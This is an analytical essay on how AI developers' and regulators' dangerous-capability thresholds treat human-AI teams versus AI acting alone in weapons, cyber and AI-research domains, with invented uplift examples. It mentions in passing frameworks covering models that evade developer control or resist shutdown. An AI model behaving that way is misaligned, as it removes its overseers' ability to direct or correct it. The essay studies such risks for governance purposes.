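# Human-AI Teams and AI Acting Alone in Dangerous Capability Thresholds

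## What a dangerous capability threshold measures, and of whom

A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or a law requires stronger safeguards on a model. These abilities include helping to make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, and doing AI research. To test whether a model has reached that level, an assessor can give it to a person and grade what the two produce together. The assessor can also give the model tools and an instruction, and grade what it produces without human help. The unit being assessed is a person with AI in the first case and AI alone in the second.

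Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on whether the test measures the AI alone or a human-AI team. Suppose a developer tests one model on one difficult planning task and counts the threshold as crossed if at least half of all attempts succeed. The test includes novices, who have no working experience in the field, and experts, who have professional training in it. The figures below are invented.

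| Who attempts the task | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 2 |
| Novice with the model | 18 |
| Expert without AI | 40 |
| Expert with the model | 72 |
| Model alone | 60 |

The model goes well over the threshold when an expert directs it, and over by less when it acts alone. When a novice directs it, it performs worse than it does alone and stays far below the threshold.

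The developer could instead count the threshold as crossed when the model multiplies a person's success by at least five. The model would then cross the threshold with the novice, whose success rose ninefold, but no longer with the expert, whose success less than doubled. This rule can't be applied to the model acting alone, because there is no person whose success it could multiply.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices, defined as people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments. Novices with AI beat experts without AI on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. Models working alone often beat novices using them.

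### What thresholds are for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework built on thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises these frameworks as requiring tighter security around a model and tighter controls on its deployment once a threshold is reached. Which evidence triggers these measures depends on whether the threshold is defined for an AI acting alone or for a human-AI team.

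Thresholds for misuse usually measure how much a model helps a person, and they depend on who that person is. A weapon needs somebody who wants it, obtains the materials and does the physical work, and a language model does none of this on its own. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for instance, cover help to people with a basic technical background for known weapons (CB-1) and to expert-backed teams for novel ones (CB-2).

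Autonomy thresholds measure what an AI can do alone, because their drafters worry about work that goes ahead without a person, above all AI research done by AI. People serve only as the standard of comparison. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, described one such comparison in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. Anthropic had argued, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers.

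One model can therefore receive several verdicts at once. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also placed the model well below its own engineers at automated AI research. A month later, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report accompanying the release, OpenAI treated its new models as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, but found that none reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

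These verdicts differ in task as well as in unit, so they cannot show how much the unit alone matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities, or to automating expert-level work, without specifying whether the human in the comparison also has AI.

### Three conditions for one task

To isolate the unit, researchers have to hold the task fixed and change who does it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended at least three conditions:

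- **Human alone.** A person or a team does the task without AI, but with web search, documentation and the other resources people ordinarily have.
- **AI alone.** The AI system does the same task independently.
- **Human with AI.** A person or a team does the task with AI's help, through the kind of interface that real users have.

Comparing people who have AI with people who don't shows what the AI added. Testing the AI alone as well helps observers distinguish skilled collaboration from copying, because a person who copies out the AI's answer will score as well as the AI.

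In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to groups by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in whether they have AI. The control group works without AI, and its results estimate how the other participants would have performed without it. A confidence interval is a range of values for the true effect that fit the data at a stated level, usually 95%. Small trials give wide intervals. Participants in a computer-based test answer questions or write plans and code, while those in a laboratory test do physical work at a bench.

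Strong model scores on knowledge tests may overestimate AI's effect on laboratory work, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The paper reports a randomised laboratory trial in which AI seemed to help novices get further through the procedures without raising the share who completed them in the time allowed.

Both kinds of test also rely on proxies, which are safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones nobody may run. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a proxy only if it predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest, for example, that it should explain more than a quarter of the variation in that performance (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25). This is a modest requirement, since a proxy could meet it and leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

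It is hard to keep a control group from using AI, because participants can open a chatbot on their own time and ordinary search engines now show AI-written answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists both problems. If this help is useful, it raises the control group's scores and makes the measured effect of AI too small.

### The uplift ratio and the synergy ratio

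Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than the same kind of person does with other available tools. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio. Write H for the performance of people alone, AI for the performance of the system alone, and HAI for the performance of people with AI. The uplift ratio is then

U = HAI / H

and the synergy ratio, which sets the pair against whichever of its members is stronger alone, is

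S = HAI / max(H, AI).

A U of 1 means that AI made no difference to the person. An S above 1 means that person and AI together did better than either could separately, and an S below 1 means that one of them would have done better without the other. For the invented figures above the results are:

| Person | H | AI | HAI | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 60 | 18 | 18/2 = 9 | 18/60 = 0.3 |
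| Expert | 40 | 60 | 72 | 72/40 = 1.8 | 72/60 = 1.2 |

A novice gains a great deal from working with a model but still leaves most of its abilities unused. This is a failure of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. An expert gains proportionally less but contributes something the model lacks.

Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio because it has no units, so a trial scored in percentages can be compared with one scored in items per minute. But when the score is a success rate, U can never exceed 1/H. An expert who succeeds 40% of the time unaided can reach a U of at most 2.5, so a rule that requires a U of 5 would never register experts, however good the model became. Subtracting the unaided score instead of dividing by it changes the ranking, since the model adds 16 successes per hundred attempts for the novice and 32 for the expert.

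At the other end, U grows without limit as H approaches zero. If no novice succeeds unaided but some succeed with AI, calculating U means dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues set U to infinity in that case and call it a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made an incapable actor capable and that the case deserves the closest scrutiny.

The reasoning is sound within its limits, but the flag is easy to raise. One success in a hundred attempts with AI raises it just as ninety would. A small control group can also raise it by chance. If unaided people really succeed one time in ten, a control group of ten will still contain no successes in about 35% of trials, making U infinite.

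People can still fail often when U is large, because nine times a small number is often still a small number. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so more than four in five answers were still wrong. (Their headline figure of 4.16 times, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, appears to be an odds ratio; dividing the two accuracies gives about 3.4.) But a low chance of success for each person need not mean low danger. If a hundred of the invented novices each tried once, the model would raise the expected number of successes from two to eighteen.

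### Absolute capability and marginal contribution

Absolute capability is whether a human-AI team or an AI acting alone can do the task. Marginal contribution is what the AI adds to what the person could already do, so it can be measured only for a team.

Anthropic has used both standards on one task. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training, but no weapons expertise, wrote plans for a difficult virology procedure that had already been published. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve biologists with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly better than six who had only the internet. Five runs of the model alone averaged 4.0, but the groups were too small to show whether the model did better alone or with a biologist.

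So the model made a clear marginal contribution. But Anthropic had also set an absolute mark, an average below 1.8 failures in the assisted group, and neither the biologists with the model nor the model alone came near it. A simple count of complete plans would not have shown the improvement, because no participant produced a complete plan and U would have been zero divided by zero.

The two standards also gave different results in a much larger experiment, but in the opposite direction. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Amazon, describe it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans, on paper only, in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Non-experts had taken at least one college-level course in the relevant field without completing a degree in it;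 the nuclear domain had no minimum and a maximum of two courses. Some participants used a pre-release model and others used ordinary web search. The experts who graded the plans did not know which participants had used the model.

The absolute criterion was whether the model gave instruction as good as an expert teacher's in at least a tenth of the cases sampled. The model met it in all four domains, with shares from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. The marginal criterion was "material uplift" over web search, which the model met only in the radiological domain. The instruction ratings alone would have suggested that the model was dangerous in all four domains, but much of what an expert teacher can explain is evidently either available elsewhere or of limited use to a non-expert drafting a plan. The experiment had no AI-alone condition, so it cannot show whether the participants made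 full use of the model's capabilities. Before wider deployment, the developers added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the limits.

"Material" is a vague word, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had faulted a threshold that used the same phrase for not specifying how much uplift counts. Gupta and colleagues did specify an amount, requiring a difference that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Under this strict test, the chemical domain was recorded as showing no material uplift, even though the model improved the operational side of revised plans by nearly enough to count.

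Researchers disagree about how strict such tests should be. Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made, which lowers the risk of a false alarm but raises the risk of missing a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of correction because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead asks for p-values below 0.005 before anyone announces a novel effect of AI, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. For decisions about safeguards, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better case, since thresholds are meant to prompt precautions before the evidence is complete.

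Marginal measures also depend on what the control group is allowed to use. Gupta and colleagues allowed web search. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. A developer that gave its control group last year's model would measure less uplift. It might keep finding little uplift with each release, even as novices' absolute success rate rose past any level the developer had meant to guard against.

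## How companies and laws write the human partner into their thresholds

Developers usually set separate thresholds for human-AI teams and for AI acting alone, but sometimes they combine the two in one threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), a threshold can describe something an AI system might help a person do or something it might do on its own. The table compares OpenAI's thresholds with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026.

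| Threshold | Assumed person | Starting skill and resources | Comparison baseline | Must the AI act without help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Individual or group | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated | No |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Well-resourced team | For example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | No |
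| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | None | Not applicable | None | Yes |
| Anthropic: AI research, by replacement | None | Not applicable | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Yes |
| Anthropic: AI research, by acceleration | None specified | Not stated | Pace of progress without significant AI contributions | No |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | Novice | Basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No |
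| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical, first route | Expert | Not defined | None stated | No |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical, second route | None | Not applicable | None stated | Yes |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | None specified | Not stated | Existing bottlenecks, undated | Not strictly, but both examples are of automation |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | At most, someone who sets the goal | Not stated | None stated | Yes |
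| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, High | Every OpenAI researcher | Professional researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | No |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, Critical | None | Not applicable | Human research scientists, or the pace of progress in 2024 | Yes, though one of its two indicators measures only speed |

### The novice in the weapons thresholds

Anthropic has assumed much the same person for known weapons since at least May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described people with a basic technical background, funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic compared what they could achieve with full access to the model against what they could with the online resources of 2023.

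Version 3.4 keeps the technical background but drops the year, the funding and the baseline from the definition. It covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, whereas version 2.2 also included radiological and nuclear weapons.

The attacker Anthropic described in 2025 has a year, which is enough time to repeat failed work and learn from the model along the way. A study that lasts a few days or weeks therefore tests a weaker attacker. Anthropic conceded at the time that the comparison was hard to make in practice and said the note was meant to clarify the concept.

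OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background, so a civil engineer could meet Anthropic's description but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, while Anthropic's is from 2023 and includes the early chatbots. The same new model may therefore show less uplift by Anthropic's measure.

### Anthropic's revision of CB-2

The person described in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has changed more. The table shows the threshold's wording in version 2.2, where it was called CBRN-4, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and in the current version.

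| Version | Assumed team | What the model must do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Moderately resourced state programme, with skills like those of entry-level PhD biologists | Bring the team close to a world-class, state-backed weapons team | Not stated |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Help significantly | Far beyond COVID-19 |
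| 3.3 (May 2026), kept in 3.4 | Well-resourced team, for example with recent PhDs | Substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

*Claude Opus 4.8 System Card* calls the May 2026 change to the threshold a clarification of what Anthropic had always intended. Anthropic believed that its past arguments that a model did not cross the old threshold would also show that the model did not cross the new one. On its policy page, however, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the update "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and it repeated this in the change log in version 3.4.

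Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and described the change as another weakening of the policy. He objected that the new wording treats a shortage of world-leading specialists as the only obstacle that counts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also describes the change as raising the threshold.

Two hypothetical models help test these claims. The first halves the time an expert-backed team needs to develop a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still has to recruit a world-leading specialist. This model crosses the 3.0 threshold because it gives significant help, but not the 3.3 threshold, because it doesn't replace the specialist. The second model replaces the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19. It crosses the 3.3 threshold but not the 3.0 threshold, which required far greater damage.

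Each version therefore covers a model that the other does not. The new threshold is not "strictly harder" to meet, since Anthropic lowered the bar for harm, but it is also more than a "clarification" because it can change a verdict in either direction. The critics are still right about the more likely case, because a model will probably speed up trained people before it can replace the world's best specialists, and the new wording no longer counts speed by itself.

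Anthropic's older policy offers it a partial defence. Version 2.2 already described raising early-career biologists to the level of a world-class team, so the idea of replacing scarce expertise predates May 2026. But under version 2.2, a model could also qualify by substantially accelerating existing processes.

Anthropic's argument about past verdicts also doesn't cover later models. Even if every model it cleared under the old wording would pass under the new one, a later model could cross the old threshold without reaching the new one. The Opus 4.8 system card describes something close to this case. Anthropic judged that the model gave limited uplift to people who could not already develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might accelerate experts. Under version 3.0, a large enough acceleration could have put the model over the threshold.

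In every version, the threshold describes a team using the model. An assessor measures "help" by giving the model to a team, but may be tempted to measure "substitute" by comparing the model alone with a specialist.

### Measuring the pace of AI research

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who worked only remotely. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out a crossing with confidence. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later without the threshold.

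What remained was a threshold based on the pace of progress. Version 2.2 defined it through effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with gains in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold, and improvements made after training were worth about 3-fold. Together these give

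4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

so effective compute grew about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress in one would be 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. Doubling the rate of progress thus means squaring the yearly growth factor rather than multiplying it by two.

Version 3.0 kept the idea of fitting two years of progress into one, but readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1, in April 2026. Researchers' labour is only one input to AI progress, and doubling one input does not necessarily double the output. A model could therefore give every researcher an uplift ratio of 2 and remain below the threshold.

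Under version 3.4, a model can cross the threshold in either of two ways. The first, which concerns AI alone, is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the pace of progress to double, or for Anthropic to expect it to, with automated research or engineering plausibly a substantial cause. The doubled pace must exceed both what Anthropic would have expected without significant AI contributions and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without them. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further. Because the second route doesn't specify whether the AI works alone or with people, a team of people and AI could trigger it even if the AI never works alone.

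Anthropic narrowed the second route in July 2026. If progress would have fallen to half its former pace without AI, and AI restores it to that former pace, then AI has doubled the pace compared with having no AI. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed in this case, because the trend might simply continue. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which AI progress feeds on itself. This threshold therefore depends first on how fast the field is moving, while Anthropic's weapons thresholds depend on what the model adds.

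OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is much closer to a measure of uplift. A model reaches it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI treats a superhuman research agent as the early sign of this, and the late sign is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, measured by the time needed to improve models by a full generation.

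OpenAI's late sign has the same ambiguity as Anthropic's second route, since researchers with very good AI tools might also produce a fivefold speed-up. The two companies also set quite different speeds, so a threefold acceleration due to AI could cross Anthropic's only threshold for AI research without meeting OpenAI's Critical indicator.

### Experts, novices and machines in OpenAI's biology levels

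OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on that version, argues that the lower levels had helped people compare the dangers of different models.

In biology and chemistry, the two remaining levels are High and Critical. High concerns novices and known threats. A model reaches Critical if it either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or, when connected to tools and equipment, completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A reader who knows only that a model was rated Critical therefore can't tell whether the evidence was about an expert using the model or the model acting alone.

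The second route to Critical covers regulated threats as well as novel ones, so the same known weapon can put a model at High or Critical, depending only on whether a human takes part in making it. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps a novice make the weapon, and requires safeguards before release. If the model makes the weapon alone, it is Critical, and OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

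Neither level covers an expert who uses AI to make a *known* weapon. OpenAI may have assumed that such an expert needs no help, since its framework tracks only dangers that people could not already cause with the tools of about 2021. But that test also includes harms that people could not then cause at the same scale or cost, so a model that let an expert make a known weapon much faster or more cheaply could meet it without reaching the High threshold.

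### Automation as a trigger in cybersecurity

A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for High capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale, and the definition doesn't mention a person. The framework's two examples are automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

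A threshold worded in terms of automation can miss a model that greatly helps skilled people. Suppose a professional team completes four intrusions a month without AI and twelve with a model that can't complete any alone. The uplift ratio is 3, but an assessor who tested only the model would record zero completed intrusions.

OpenAI's text gives a partial answer. The word "including" comes before the examples, so automation need not be the only way to remove a bottleneck, and the team above might count if skilled labour had been its bottleneck. OpenAI also says it is worried about the volume of attacks, which is limited by the number of experts and their time when every step needs an expert. But tripling what each expert can do raises the volume too, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of a bottleneck a model must remove. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text,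 expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered both human-AI teams and AI acting alone by referring to the ability to "enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive cyberattacks. However, it listed this only as a capability to investigate, with no fixed safeguards attached, and version 3.4 has no separate cyber threshold among its four categories.

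The unit also affects which safeguards OpenAI must apply once a model is High. The framework requires safeguards against misuse, which involves a person with AI, before external release. It requires safeguards against misalignment, which involves a model acting on its own, for large-scale use inside the company. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), safety experts claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had left out the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

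OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. That phrase appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. Although OpenAI's reading fits the description of the risk, the critics' reading fits the safeguard requirement better.

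OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity covers only what AI can do alone. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. When OpenAI placed its model Astra at this level in September 2026, its *Path to Astra* paraphrased the first criterion as working "without a person guiding each step". This is looser, because a person who stepped in twice during a long operation would have intervened but would not have guided each step.

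These definitions may not last, because OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later it was still applying the existing Critical threshold to Astra.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In its September 2025 framework, the first level for weapons concerns uplift to actors with low to medium resources. This defines actors by their resources rather than their education, so a poorly funded expert and a poorly funded novice could both fit. For AI research, the company separates human-AI teams from AI acting alone more clearly than Anthropic does. One level concerns a substantial acceleration of AI progress, and another concerns a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at a comparable cost.

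Google DeepMind (2025) said the September update sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026, it added another set of markers, called tracked capability levels, in some domains.

Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, used thresholds based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, a stricter test than whether it would help. Much as OpenAI did, Meta considered people of low and moderate skill for known weapons of medium impact, and highly skilled people for the most destructive weapons. Its cybersecurity thresholds also relied on automation, such as automating a complete attack on a well-protected company network.

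### The unit in California and EU rules

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also materially contribute to the harm in one of a few ways, some of which involve a person using the model and others the model acting alone.

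For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the law covers a model that gives someone "expert-level assistance", but it doesn't specify that person's skill. It sets a rough baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

For cyberattacks, the model must act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The clause therefore excludes a devastating attack in which a skilled criminal closely directs a model, however much the model helped. A threshold that covers only automated cyberattacks leaves the same gap, and this clause lacks the word "including", which would narrow that gap. A further clause covers models that evade the control of their developer or user, which also concerns AI acting alone.

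The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is broader. Its entries for weapons and for cyber offence both cover significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. Lowering barriers mainly describes help to novices, while increasing impact also includes help to people who are already capable. A separate entry on loss of control covers models that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. The Code leaves companies to define their own capability levels within these categories.

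Both companies keep their own thresholds alongside the legal definitions. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

### How much help counts

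A threshold can specify who is being helped and the baseline for comparison without specifying how much help is enough to meet it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes the term "material uplift" as undefined, and the same criticism applies equally to Anthropic's "significantly help", OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance and California's "materially contribute".

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic admitted it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold for weapons, and said it kept a confidential list of capabilities that would prompt stronger safeguards. In version 3.4, it says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests it will use to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

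Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations in 2024, arguing that they could miss new risks or prove stricter than the real danger required. That is a fair reason not to tie a threshold to one test, but a company can still state how large an effect would worry it, as Gupta and colleagues did, and choose the test later. Without such a figure, two assessors could accept the same study and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

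## Who crosses first in theory: experts, novices or AI alone

Even if two assessors agreed on how much help from AI counts as crossing a threshold, they would still have to decide whom to test. If experts with AI reach a threshold two years before novices with AI do, a developer that tests only novices will find out two years late that experts have reached it.

Experts may cross first because they need little help. A trained biologist can already do most of a difficult project and may be stuck on only one part. Experts also ask better questions and catch more of the AI's errors, so they get better results from the same system. Some biosecurity commentators therefore see success among novices as a late warning, because trained people will by then have had useful help for much longer. They add that past attackers were often trained. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to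 make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) supports part of this argument with a mathematical model in which a highly capable actor is the most likely source of a biological attack, provided that the attack takes many steps.

One argument for worrying about novices first is that they far outnumber experts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that about 150,000 people worldwide have both a laboratory-based biology PhD and enough money to equip themselves, while about 20 million have the money and a STEM bachelor's degree. He also gave priority to non-experts because they are very unlikely to succeed today, so AI could improve their chances more. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly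 attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical difficulty, and argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available.

The expert-first and novice-first arguments can both be right about the same AI in the same year, because the first is about timing and the second is about totals. Experts could be the first to reach a given chance of success, while novices account for most of the attacks that AI makes possible.

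### A model with three steps

An invented example shows how. Suppose a dangerous project has three steps: knowing what to do, judging whether it is working, and doing the physical work. A person's chance of success is the product of their scores on the three steps. For an expert without AI it is

0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.112

and for a novice without AI it is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0015.

The AI scores 0.3 on both knowledge and judgement in year 1, 0.5 in year 2, 0.7 in year 3 and 0.9 in year 4. It can't do physical work. At each step, a team uses the person or the AI, whichever is better. Experts can use all of the AI's ability, but novices can use only 60% of it, so an AI that scores 0.5 counts as 0.3 when a novice uses it. A unit crosses the threshold when its chance of success reaches 20%.

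| Unit | Without AI | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with AI | 0.112 | 0.168 | **0.280** | 0.392 | 0.648 |
| Novice with AI, drawing out 60% | 0.0015 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| Novice with AI, drawing out 95% | 0.0015 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.133 | **0.219** |
| AI alone | Not applicable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Experts cross the threshold in year 2. Poor judgement had kept them below it, and the AI raises their judgement score from 0.2 to 0.5, although it still has less knowledge than they do.

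Novices who draw out 60% of the AI's ability have not crossed by year 4, and no later AI would get them across, because even a perfect one would leave them at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 11%. Novices who draw out 95% cross in year 4, as would any who drew out more than about 91%. A novice's crossing date therefore depends heavily on elicitation. A developer could bring that date forward without making the AI more knowledgeable, for instance by training it to ask users for details they forget to give.

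The AI alone never crosses, because it scores zero on the physical step, which makes the whole product zero. Automated equipment would change that. With machines as good as a novice's hands, the AI alone would reach 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 in year 4, slightly better than novices who use it well, because even they lose some of its ability. With machines as good as an expert's hands, it would reach exactly 20% in year 2, the same year as the experts.

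If the threshold measures uplift instead of absolute success, novices cross it before experts rather than after them. In year 2 the uplift ratio is 0.28 / 0.112 = 2.5 for experts and 0.027 / 0.0015 = 18 for novices. If the developer had set its threshold at a fivefold uplift, novices would have crossed in year 1, with a ratio of 6.5, and experts in year 4, with a ratio of 5.8.

Novices would also produce more successes in total than experts, if enough of them are willing to try. Suppose there are 100 willing novices for every willing expert, and each person tries once in year 2. The expected number of successes is 2.7 for the novices and 0.28 for the expert, so novices account for about nine successes in ten, even though each novice is far below the threshold. With only ten willing novices per expert, the two groups would contribute about equally. Without AI, it would take about 75 novices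 to match one expert.

### What the three-step model leaves out

The model takes the better of person and AI at each step, which assumes that the person can tell which is better. Novices often can't, and experts may reject good advice because they are overconfident. The 60% figure accounts only roughly for the novices' difficulty, and nothing in the model accounts for the experts' overconfidence. Assuming that experts draw out the AI's full ability therefore favors them, although in this example they would still cross the threshold in year 2 if they drew out only 72% of it.

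The model also assumes that AI doesn't improve a person's physical skill. But an AI might coach somebody through a procedure or work out from a photograph why it failed. If coaching raised the novice's physical score from 0.3 to 0.7, novices would cross in year 4, even while drawing out only 60% of the AI's ability. The effect of coaching is hard to measure. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) listed tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and struggle to write down, as one reason AI's contribution to biology is difficult to quantify. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no increase in the share of novices who finished.

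People can also try again. A novice with a 2.7% chance per attempt would have a 22% chance of at least one success in nine independent attempts. Attempts are rarely independent, because somebody who misunderstands a step will probably keep misunderstanding it. But an AI that explained the failure would make the next attempt more likely to succeed, and a model that assumes one attempt per person leaves out this effect.

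Finally, three steps are too few to cover the whole process. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommended analysing the whole chain of stages in developing and deploying a harmful biological substance. Its judgement that the evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk applies to the much weaker models of that time, but the recommendation still holds. Each additional stage multiplies the chance of success by a probability below one, which is usually lower for a novice.

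### How the number of steps changes who matters

Sandberg and Nelson built their model around this effect. In it, an actor has to pass several independent steps between forming an intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, so it is low for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. Power follows a power-law distribution, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones.

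An expert's advantage over a novice multiplies with each step a task requires. In a simplified example, suppose an expert is three times as likely as a novice to pass any given step, and there are 100 novices for each expert. Over five steps, the expert is 3⁵, or 243, times as likely to succeed, which outweighs the novices' numbers. Removing one step reduces that advantage to 3⁴, or 81, so most of the risk now comes from novices. *Who Should We Fear More* also reports that highly capable actors are the more likely source of an event when the chain is long, but that weaker ones quickly overtake them as it gets shorter.

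If an AI performs a step well for everybody, the effect is nearly the same as removing that step. In the three-step example, an expert is 75 times as likely to succeed as a novice when neither has AI. By year 4, the AI supplies both the knowledge and the judgement, and the expert is only about seven times as likely to succeed. The remaining advantage comes from the expert's better physical skill and better use of the AI.

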